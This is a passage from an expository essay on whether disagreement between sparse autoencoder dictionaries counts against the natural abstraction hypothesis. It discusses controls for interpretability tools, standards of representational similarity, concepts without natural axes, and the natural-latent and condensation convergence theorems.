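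In practice nobody knows for certain whether a tool is reliable. If you give its reliability a probability of 0.5 too, independently of the hypothesis, a mismatch lowers your confidence in natural abstractions to about 0.37 and your confidence in the tool to about 0.39. The probability that the hypothesis is true and the tool is reliable falls most, from 0.25 to 0.07, which illustrates Duhem's point. A mismatch counts less against natural abstractions if you already doubted the tool. If you had given its reliability a probability of only 0.2, your confidence in natural abstractions would fall only to about 0.44.

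### What controls are for

Researchers can test how reliable a tool is by running it on a system where they already know the answer (a positive control), which shows how often the tool misses what is there. They can also run it on a system where there is nothing to find (a null control), which shows how often it reports something anyway.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous null control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places in the brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

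Korznikov and colleagues ran a positive control for SAEs. They created artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors, adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 to make each one. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, giving each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When every direction was equally common, one kind of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The other three kinds recovered almost nothing, and one of them found only 3 directions despite an explained variance of about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real networks. The most common direction appeared in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, with nearly all the recovered directions among the most common.

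This matters for the 42% figure, because Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs. If two dictionaries both recovered the most common 43% of the true directions and filled the remaining places with features that depended on their random seeds, they would match on roughly 43% of their features, even though the data had exactly one correct list. The closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence, since the setups are very different. But a match rate of that size can occur even when a network has definite concepts.

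The artificial data were also simpler than a real network's activity, because the directions appeared independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder. That seems plausible, though it assumes that real activity is a sum of separate features, which is part of what critics dispute.

As a null control, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests. The best of them scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a single feature could identify a concept such as the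 topic of a news story. The ordinary SAEs were still better at reconstruction in all 30 statistical comparisons and better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30, so training does help, but much less than one would infer from the high scores alone.

The 0.8 rule limits how closely features from different seeds can match. If a unit-length direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its random start, its component at right angles to that start has length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Suppose two such directions from different seeds both point as far towards the same concept as this allows. Their random starts are almost at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the two directions will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Two dictionaries of such directions would share almost no features by the standard count, even though people would find both easy to interpret.

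Probes need null controls as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the same probes ran on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained network was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The p-value is (1 + k) / 101, where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network, so it can't go below about 0.01.

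Another of the experiments shows why the choice of null control matters. Probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept their trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained network finished clearly above that. This comparison shows that the later layers add something, but it can't show that geographic information was absent before them, because the embeddings were also trained.

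The most useful null control for disagreement between dictionaries would be to train two SAEs with different seeds on one random network and count the matching features. If 40% of the features matched there too, a similar figure on a trained network would not be evidence of learned concepts. If only 5% matched, learning would be the obvious explanation for most of the matches on the trained network.

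### When blaming the method becomes an excuse

By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and blamed the assumption that they knew about all the planets. They used the deviations to work out where to look for another one, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers again kept the theory and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time the theory was at fault.

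Blaming an assumption is reasonable when you can check it separately. By that standard, it is currently reasonable to blame SAEs, because their failures on artificial data don't depend on whether natural abstractions exist. Three of the four kinds failed even under the easiest conditions, and TopK failed to recover most of the list once some directions were rare.

The defence would be much weaker if a tool recovered known concepts from realistic data, gave the same result from every seed on a single network, and still found different concepts in different networks. A defender who blamed that tool too, without pointing to a control it had failed, would be making excuses. Defenders could avoid this by saying in advance which controls a tool has to pass before they would accept a mismatch from it. They should apply the same standard to matches. *Case Study* argues that if a tool can't produce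 the same result twice, the result can't be valid, however compelling a single run looks. This applies even if the dictionary is full of familiar human concepts.

If the methods are entirely at fault, the disagreement doesn't count against the hypothesis, but nobody can yet rely on the dictionaries they produce to find human concepts inside an AI system.

Better methods may not be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, in reply to people who expect them to fix the problem, that many of the fixes so far are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. It also argues that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. A defender who expects a better tool to end the disagreement is assuming that a network's activity has one best division into parts. If it has several equally good ones, two flawless tools could still give different answers.

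## The view that it counts against unique parts but not against shared content

If there are several equally good ways to divide a network's activity, two dictionaries can differ in every part and still describe the same content. On this middle view, the mismatches count against there being one correct list of parts, but not against the idea that different minds pick up the same content.

The view is older than the use of SAEs to interpret language models. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starts, then tried to pair up the neurons. Some neurons had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation close to 1, while the worst-matched neurons correlated at only about 0.3 with their best available partner. Li and colleagues suggested one possible reason: one network might use six neurons to cover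 the ways human faces vary, while another uses five. One-to-one pairing would then leave the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner, even though the second network covers the same variation. They concluded that the networks shared subspaces but not the particular directions used to span them. They also thought that some mismatches occurred because a rare feature was present in one network and absent from another.

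Whether two networks learned the same thing therefore depends on which differences you are willing to ignore.

### A ladder of sameness

Suppose you show the same inputs to two networks and write down each network's activity as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Call the tables R and S. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, classify standards of sameness by the changes they ignore. This gives a ladder, with the strictest standard at the top:

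- Identical parts: S = R. Neuron 12 does exactly the same thing in both networks.
- The same parts in another order: S = RP, where P only shuffles the columns.
- The same space after a rotation: S = RQ, where Q rotates or reflects the whole space. The columns change, but the distances and angles between inputs don't.
- The same space after an invertible linear map: S = RA, where A is any matrix that another matrix can undo. A can stretch some directions and squash others, so distances and angles change too.
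- The same information: S = g(R), where g is any rule, however complicated, that another rule can undo.

The survey's hierarchy ends with linear maps plus a constant shift. The information step goes further, and it belongs on the ladder because claim 1a is about information.

Hardly anyone objects to ignoring the order of the neurons. Ignoring rotations is more doubtful, because the axes sometimes have meanings. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". That axis would lose its meaning if the vectors were rotated.

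Researchers disagree about whether to ignore differences between representations that amount to a linear map. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo the map. That layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, so if the two networks' representations R and S are related by S = RA, the second network can use the weights A⁻¹W and get S(A⁻¹W) = RW, the same result as the first network. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) accordingly treats two groups of neurons that differ by a linear map and a shift as having learned essentially the same representation.

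The argument against this standard is that it can be far too easy to meet. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proves that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives all tables the same score when there are at least as many neurons as inputs and no input's row is a linear combination of the others. With 500 inputs and 768 neurons, a trained network and a random one could count as the same. Linear sameness is therefore informative only when there are many more inputs than neurons.

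Shared information can be even weaker evidence of shared concepts. A scrambled photograph has the same information as the original if you know how to unscramble it. If two networks each have an early layer that keeps every detail of the input, those layers have the same information even if the networks have no concepts in common. Sharing information is a demanding standard only for summaries, which discard most of the detail.

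Ann and Ben, who tracked different variables for the same gear, share information but not a linear map, because no matrix turns ω and T into ωT and ω/T. But suppose they both record logarithms:

log u = log ω + log T
log v = log ω − log T

Ben's numbers are now just Ann's reflected, rotated and uniformly stretched by √2. How similar two minds look can depend on something as minor as the scale they use for their numbers.

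Another common criterion doesn't fit on the ladder. For each input, you find the k other inputs whose vectors are closest to it in each network, then compare the two networks' lists. If k is 10 and the lists share six inputs, they contain 14 different inputs in total, and the usual score is 6/14, or about 0.43.

Rotations don't change these lists of nearest neighbours, but other linear maps can. If three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three moves the second to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest. Networks can also share neighbours without being related by a linear map. If you bend a line of evenly spaced points into a gentle arc, every point keeps its neighbours, but no linear map can bend a line. Shared neighbours show that two networks treat the same inputs as similar, which is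 arguably closer to sharing a concept than being linearly related or sharing information is. The EPFL researchers found this kind of local agreement between networks.

### Which claim each kind of disagreement threatens

| What the networks share | What they don't share | What this threatens |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts in another order | The order | Nothing |
| The same space after a rotation | Individual parts | 1b, if the parts are the networks' own concepts |
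| The same space after a linear map | Distances and angles | 1b, if the networks also draw the boundaries of concepts differently |
| The same information | Any linear map between them | 1c, if each network's concepts are hard for the other to learn |
| Only some information | The rest | 1a and 1c |

If the same inputs have different neighbours in two networks, that mainly threatens 1b, because the networks may group things differently and so generalise differently from the same examples.

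The last row needs care because 1a allows each mind to learn only a subset of the shared information. The black-and-white camera in *Abstractions are not Natural* can't detect blue, but this is consistent with 1a. A better test would be to compare many networks and keep a running total of the information that at least one of them has. If 1a is true, the total should level off. If the hundredth network still added as much as the second, that would be strong evidence against 1a. To test 1c, you could give a network examples of a concept it lacks and see whether it learns the concept. None of these comparisons can establish 1d unless they include people.

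Two dictionaries trained on one network can't test 1a, because if both are accurate, they reconstruct the same activation vectors and so share content automatically. A defender can use this to explain why mismatched features count little against the hypothesis, but can't treat the shared content as evidence that different minds converge.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

Two dictionaries can be equally good and have no features in common. Suppose, for example, that the activation vectors lie in a plane and are spread evenly in all directions. Dictionary A has three features, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary B has three features, pointing at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

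Either dictionary can rebuild any point exactly, using the features on either side of it. Take the point of length 1 at 30 degrees, which has coordinates (0.866, 0.5). Dictionary A uses its features at 0 and 120 degrees:

1.155 × (1, 0) + 0.577 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.866, 0.5)

Dictionary B uses its features at 60 and 300 degrees:

1.155 × (0.5, 0.866) + 0.577 × (0.5, −0.866) = (0.866, 0.5)

Neither A nor B ever needs more than two features or a negative coefficient, and they are equally sparse on average. Rotating the plane by 60 degrees turns A into B and leaves the data looking the same, so any score that depends only on accuracy and sparsity must be equal for both. For points of length 1, for instance, the coefficients add up to about 1.65 on average in both.

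But by the usual count, the dictionaries share no features, even though they span the same plane. Each feature in A is 60 degrees from its two nearest neighbours in B, a cosine of 0.5, and points directly away from the third. None of these pairs reaches a matching threshold of 0.7.

The match rate depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose each seed rotates the dictionary by a random angle. At a threshold of 0.7, all three features would match in about 76% of pairs of seeds, and none would match in the other 24%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the 76% to 43%, even though the content is unchanged. Features that match at 0.7 can still be as much as 45 degrees apart.

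If every point instead lay within 5 degrees of 0, 120 or 240 degrees, dictionary A could represent each point with one feature and leave less than 1% of the point's squared length unexplained. For a point at exactly 120 degrees, dictionary B's best single feature would leave 75% unexplained, and B would need two features at full strength to rebuild the point exactly, where A needs one. Sparsity would then favour A, and B would be the wrong dictionary for an SAE to learn.

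So whether there is a best set of parts depends on how the data are arranged. There are general theorems about this. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that when data really are made from a few directions at a time, they typically have only one such description, apart from the order and scale of the parts, given enough random samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. If there are m directions and each sample combines k of them, a sufficient number of samples is

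N = m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For three directions used one at a time, that is three samples. For 100 directions used five at a time, it is about 30 billion, although in practice far fewer might do.

The guarantee requires that no two combinations of k directions give the same point. In a plane, that is possible only if k is 1, so the theorem covers the clustered data but not the evenly spread data. The theorem also assumes that you find a dictionary that fits, and Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that SAE training can miss directions that are there.

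Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 true directions, 80 spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight directions. The 80 reappeared with nearly every SAE seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane much better than they recovered the 20 directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues see a similar pattern in GPT-2, where features that rarely reappear still fall within reproducible subspaces, though they don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

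This result partly supports the middle view, since it shows that dictionaries can have different parts but span roughly the same space. But this plane did have a correct list of 20 parts, which the SAEs failed to find. So a mismatch confined to a shared subspace doesn't prove that there are no unique parts there. It is evidence against unique parts only to the extent that you trust the tool to find them when they exist.

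### Concepts without natural axes

It would be strange to expect some concepts to have a unique set of parts. Time of year, like compass direction and hue, forms a circle, and nothing about a circle determines how many parts to divide it into. The traditional Hindu calendar has six seasons and the European one has four. Someone who grew up with four can learn the six in a few minutes, and nobody would conclude that the two cultures have incompatible ideas of the year.

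Language models seem to represent some concepts this way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) developed a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature is really several simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or into parts that don't occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split in either way. A point's horizontal position leaves only one or two possible vertical positions, however you turn the axes.

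Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For the days in GPT-2, even the rotation that best separated the two axes left them sharing about 0.95 bits of information, whereas independent axes would share none. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used such circles to do calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

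Days are a weaker example than time of year, because there are exactly seven of them and a dictionary could sensibly have a feature for each. Colour is a better example than days. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. An SAE could represent such a surface with a few directions that together span the space it lies in, or it could tile the surface with features that each cover a small patch.

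In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs use a messy mixture of the two and need many more features than the surface has dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. They suggest that this explains much of why features differ between seeds, because there are many equally valid ways to lay the tiles. If so, it is a mistake to ask which tile is the concept of colour, since only the whole group represents it.

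They also compared five ways of grouping related features, using features for colours, days and temperature. The cosine between directions failed to separate the three groups. Measures based on which features are active together, or tend not to be, did much better. This is a problem for counting matches by cosine, because two dictionaries could each have a full set of colour features without the cosine showing that both sets are about colour.

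All this suggests a weaker version of 1b. There could be a roughly discrete list of natural abstractions in which some entries are whole spaces, such as hue or time of year, with no preferred way to divide them. This version allows two minds to divide hue differently, but it still predicts that neither will rely on features that mix hue with time of year. If a gear's speed and temperature vary independently, Ben would still be an exception, because they are separate entries and he has blended them.

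Independence doesn't always identify the entries, though. If two independent quantities both follow a bell curve with the same spread, their joint distribution looks the same from every angle, so the values along any two perpendicular axes are independent. This feature would be reducible under Engels and colleagues' test, but the test wouldn't favour any particular pair of parts. To choose a pair, you would have to look at how the network uses the space, or at what else in the world depends on each quantity.

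### Is shared content enough?

This view might disappoint someone who adopted the natural abstraction hypothesis because it promised a list of concepts. Shared information alone is a weak requirement, since even a scrambled photograph shares information with the original. The argument from children's word learning also needs a short list of candidate concepts, which shared information doesn't supply. If every blend of the relevant quantities were an equally good candidate, one or two examples would leave a child with far too many possible meanings for a word.

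This objection is convincing against a version of the hypothesis that drops 1b altogether, but less so against the version with whole spaces as entries. A child who already treats similar hues as similar can learn from one teal object roughly where teal lies on the colour surface, though not exactly where it ends. This depends more on sharing which hues are neighbours than on sharing axes.

Defenders can also point out that the theory never predicted identical parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two minds make the same predictions and each has a natural latent for the same observations, each latent determines the other. The latents therefore contain the same information, which is the weakest step on the ladder. One of their examples is the colour of a bike, which can be read from any small patch of a picture of it. One mind could store the colour as a hue and a brightness and another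 as amounts of red, green and blue, and the theorem doesn't establish which is better.

Wentworth has said that natural abstraction doesn't depend on how a mind encodes each small region of the world. He does rule out mixing variables from regions that are far apart, because the world's local structure makes such mixtures unhelpful. A critic replied that physicists describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which mixes information from all over the collection. The reply seems fair, and it means that locality alone can't pick out the right variables.

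The more practical worry is that humans might not be able to tell which concept an AI system is using. The alignment writer Charlie Steiner has argued that there may be too many natural abstractions, many of them very similar. If so, finding a concept in a network that looks like "what humans value" gives little assurance, since the network may be using a slightly different one. *contra steiner on too many natural abstractions*, a reply its author calls unconfident, proposes treating naturalness as a matter of degree, averaged over many learning algorithms and many representations of the world and weighted by their efficiency. A commenter objected that this seems to concede the point, because a system looking for the most natural concept nearby would then learn something other than human values.

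This is worse when the dictionaries share a space but not parts, because the candidates can form a continuum. In the evenly spread plane, one researcher might take the direction at 0 degrees as the concept of interest and another the direction at 60, and they couldn't determine from either dictionary which was right.

A researcher could use labelled examples to find a concept without knowing how either dictionary divides the space. Suppose a probe w reads the concept from the first network's activity R, so that Rw gives the right answers. If the second network's activity is S = RA, with A invertible, the probe A⁻¹w gives the same answers there, because S(A⁻¹w) = Rw. If the networks shared information but were not related by a linear map, the translated probe might be a very complicated function, and finding it could take more labelled data than anyone has. So for anyone who wants to find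 human concepts inside an AI system, a linear map between networks is much more useful than shared information alone, and matching parts add less than one might expect.

Unique parts are still useful, because researchers use dictionaries partly in the hope of discovering concepts they didn't know to label, such as a plan the system has not been asked about. If a space has no preferred parts, researchers can still learn that two networks share it, but they will have to work out for themselves what to look for in it.

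## What the convergence theorems promise

Whether mismatched dictionaries count against the theory of natural abstractions depends on what the theory predicts. Its central theorems concern when two minds that make the same predictions must also share a concept. Under certain conditions they must share information, but whether they must also divide that information into the same parts depends on what they are modelling.

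### Equal predictions from different models

Any such theorem has to overcome the problem that Quine made famous, which a coin of unknown bias illustrates. Suppose Ann and Ben, who tracked the same gear with different variables, now predict the coin's flips. Ann's model has a variable for the bias, and she starts by treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ben keeps a tally instead, with no variable for the bias, and after h heads in n flips he gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads.

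After 7 heads in 10 flips, Ann and Ben both answer 8/12, or about 0.67, and they agree on the probability of every possible sequence. No experiment on the coin could show that one of them has the right model.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Ann can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Ben's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. They assume that Ann and Ben divide what they see into the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of flips or two distant patches of a scene, and assign the same probabilities to them. Ann and Ben may disagree about other observables, and each may use any latent variable that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are connected.

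This last requirement is called mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The coin's bias is a mediator between two batches of flips. If you already know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second any better.

The other condition is redundancy. A latent variable is redundant if you can work it out from either observable alone:

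Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as the observables. You can measure the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the molecules in the other.

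### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The main theorem is that any mediator M between X₁ and X₂ determines any redundant variable R. Information that appears in both X₁ and X₂ must also be in whatever explains their connection.

The exact version has a short proof. For a fixed value of M, let p be the probability that R equals r. You can compute R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, so the probability that both computations give r is p². But the two computations always agree, so this probability is also p. Then p² = p, so p is 0 or 1, and only one value of R is possible for each value of M.

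Ben's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Ann's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Ben's determines it, regardless of which mediator Ben has or how he found it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Ann's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and she wants a guarantee that she can compute it from whatever mediating latent Ben uses. Ben could use X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and anything else, or he could likewise use X₂. Ann must therefore be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So under these assumptions, only natural latents are guaranteed to be translatable.

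Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem needs to tolerate errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once you know M, and the redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about R that remains after you see just one observable. The uncertainty about R that remains once you know M is then at most

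H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

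Whether a latent is redundant depends on how much data each observable contains. A single roll of a die gives little information about the die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. But 500 rolls give a good estimate, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping the rolls into two or three chunks, because redundancy across two or three observables is enough to show that two agents' latents match.

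### When the predictions are only nearly equal

The error bound assumes that Ann and Ben make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which two models make nearly identical predictions but their natural latents are not nearly identical.

Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of a million bits each. Ann is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁ and assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the strings being unrelated. Ben reverses these probabilities. Ann's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Ben's is empty. Yet their predictions for all two million bits differ by only about 50 bits in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure.

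This is less alarming than it sounds, because Ann and Ben disagree about something important, and looking at the strings would settle it. But it is a warning for anyone comparing neural networks by their average prediction error, because a gap of 50 bits in two million would be very hard to notice, and two networks that far apart could have natural latents with nothing in common.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also proposes repairs. One assumes that the environment has a single true distribution and defines natural latents by that distribution. Another uses a particular latent, built by redrawing each observable at random given the others, which avoids the problem in this example.

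Other parts of the theory have been less stable than the main theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work allowed a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent. One observable doesn't have to determine a stochastic latent, but once that observable is known, the other must add no information about the latent. They later called their paper on these latents mediocre, mostly because the guarantees were weaker. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, though, so it would be useful to know that a deterministic latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. They announced a proof of this in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025, then found an invalid step that they couldn't repair, and posted a new proof in August 2026.

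Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted another of their results, about whether a latent variable stays redundant when you redraw it at random. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces it with a version that measures error differently. None of this affects the translation theorem, whose exact form depends only on the short argument about p² = p.

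### A natural latent need not exist

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of some quantity and are independent once you know that value. Many pairs of observables don't meet these conditions.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips that agree 80% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so a constant is the only thing you could compute from either coin alone and always get the same answer. A constant can't explain why the coins tend to agree, so there is no natural latent. The theory allows Ann to use X₁ as her latent variable and Ben to use X₂. Both latents mediate between the coins and lead to the same predictions, but Ben's leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about Ann's single bit.

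Some everyday concepts also fail the strict condition. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, although it may be across larger pieces or fragments of DNA. The theory's developers accept that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. They would like a condition that requires, roughly, that you could recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. But the obvious version fails, because a code can spread a message over many variables so that you can recover it from any 2% of them but learn nothing about it from any single one.

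The guarantee currently covers concepts like temperature better than concepts like dog. Wentworth and Lorell say interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate. For most of the concepts people hope to find in AI systems, nobody has measured how large the errors are.

### Two shared bits

Two minds can break even an exact natural latent into different parts. Let S and T be independent fair bits. The observables X₁ and X₂ each contain both bits, plus some noise of their own. The pair (S, T) is a natural latent because you can read it off either observable, and once you know it, only unrelated noise is left.

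Ann stores S and T. Ben stores S and "S xor T", which is 1 if S and T differ and 0 if they are the same.

| S | T | S xor T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann's pair determines Ben's, and Ben can recover T by flipping S whenever his second bit is 1. They therefore have the same natural latent, as the theorem requires. But if you compared their stored bits one by one, only S would match. Ben's second bit, S xor T, is uncorrelated with Ann's T because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value T has.

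There are only three ways to split four equally likely cases into two halves, and they correspond to the bits S, T and S xor T. Any two of these bits fully identify the case, and any two different pairs share exactly one bit. A researcher comparing two minds that use different pairs would report a 50% match, even though both minds have the same information.

Nothing about X₁ and X₂ favours Ann's list over Ben's. But suppose there are four other observables, each with its own noise. X₃ and X₄ share only S, so their natural latent is S. X₅ and X₆ share only T, so their natural latent is T. No pair shares only S xor T. This gives us a reason to treat S and T as separate things, just as we have a reason to separate a gear's speed from its temperature when a neighbouring gear responds to the speed and a hand responds to the temperature.

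So the theorem fixes the information that two minds share, but it fixes the parts of that information only where different groups of observables share different parts. Ben's two bits together determine T, which is all the theorem requires, so he still doesn't have to store T by itself. But he has to consult both bits to describe what X₅ and X₆ have in common.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a reason to prefer Ann's way of storing the bits. In *Condensation*, Abram Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, whose answers are in a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The less total text the clerk has to fetch, the better the set of notebooks.

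A notebook with several tags is useful because it stores what several answers have in common. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject had its own chapter on them, the clerk would have to carry the same material twice for a guest who asked about both.

In Eisenstat's mathematics, the notebooks are latent variables and the questions are "given variables", which play the role of observables. A notebook may rely on others with wider tags, because the clerk always fetches those too. The cost of a set of questions Q is therefore a sum of conditional entropies, with one term for each latent variable L that has a tag in Q:

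cost(Q) = sum of H(L | all latent variables with wider tags) ≥ H(Q)

Here "wider" means having all of L's tags and at least one more. The cost can't be lower than H(Q), the information in the answers. If it equals H(Q) for every Q, Eisenstat calls the system a perfect condensation.

Ann can file her bits perfectly by tagging S with observables 1 to 4, tagging T with 1, 2, 5 and 6, and giving each bit of noise its own notebook. A guest who asks about X₅ gets T and one bit of noise, which are exactly the two bits X₅ contains. Ben needs both of his shared bits to reconstruct T, so his guest gets three bits for the same question. He could add a separate copy of T for X₅ and X₆, but then a guest who asked about X₁ and X₅ together would get an extra bit.

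If X₁ and X₂ were the only observables, though, S and T would have the same tags. Condensation treats latent variables with the same tags as one variable, so it wouldn't favour any way of dividing the pair. That fits the weaker version of 1b, in which some entries on the list of natural abstractions are whole spaces.

Eisenstat's convergence theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of tags, the collection of latent variables with at least those tags in one condensation determines the matching collection in the other, and vice versa. The condensations may therefore differ in whether they put some information in a latent variable with only those tags or in one with those tags and more, but the two collections must contain the same information in total. Another version of the theorem covers condensations that are only approximately perfect.

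A natural latent is a simple case of condensation. You put the natural latent in one notebook with every tag, and the rest of each observable in its own notebook. The agreement between two natural latents then follows from the agreement between two condensations. Condensation also describes many overlapping concepts at once, including the noise, which the theory of natural latents leaves out.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose the three given variables are S, T and S xor T, where S and T are independent fair bits. Any two of the three are independent, so no two share information that could go in a common notebook. But with three separate notebooks, a guest who asks for everything has to read three bits, even though the answers contain only two bits of information, because the third follows from the first two. If everything went in one notebook instead,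 a guest who asked a single question would have to read more than the one bit needed to answer it.

Demski also finds some of the rules artificial as a model of thinking. The clerks can do unlimited calculation without penalty, and the results depend on guests asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a relevant tag. He reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents can have in common even if there is no one correct way to represent the world. The current mathematics doesn't reflect that preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, apart from how each one is encoded.

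### One-to-one or few-to-one

*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), a later post and the first in a series on open problems, bears directly on how researchers match features. It describes "almost perfect" condensations, which have a limited number of latent variables. You can reconstruct each latent variable from any large enough group of the observables it serves, with help from wider latent variables. The latent variables are also nearly independent, apart from what they get from wider ones.

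How closely two almost perfect condensations correspond depends on whether their latent variables are well separated, meaning that no two serve nearly the same observables:

- If both are well separated, their latent variables should match one to one.
- If only one is, each of its latent variables should match a group in the other.
- If neither is, a small set of latent variables in one still determines each latent variable in the other.

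Eisenstat's example of a good case is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If each die contributes to many observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set, any other good description should have to reproduce the dice's biases. He calls for less artificial examples.

The one-to-one match can fail for a random walk, in which a point starts at zero and moves one step up or down at random, 1,000 times. Given the point's position at step 500, its earlier path is independent of its later one, so Ann can organise her description around that position, then split each half in the same way. Ben can start from step 520 instead. Both descriptions meet the independence condition exactly, and neither starting point is better.

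Knowing Ben's position at step 520 leaves an uncertainty of about four steps in Ann's position at step 500. If his description also includes step 490, the uncertainty falls to under three steps, and positions closer to step 500 reduce it further. Eisenstat expects a few variables in one description to determine each variable in the other fairly well, even though no variable has an exact counterpart. He sees a similar difficulty in visual scenes, where a latent variable for a tree's position and one for a large branch may share too many observables to be well separated.

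Counting one-to-one matches between dictionaries therefore tests a prediction that holds only in the theory's best case. Low match rates are still a problem for a defender who expects well-separated concepts, but one who has allowed for the second or third case should look for small groups of features that determine each other.

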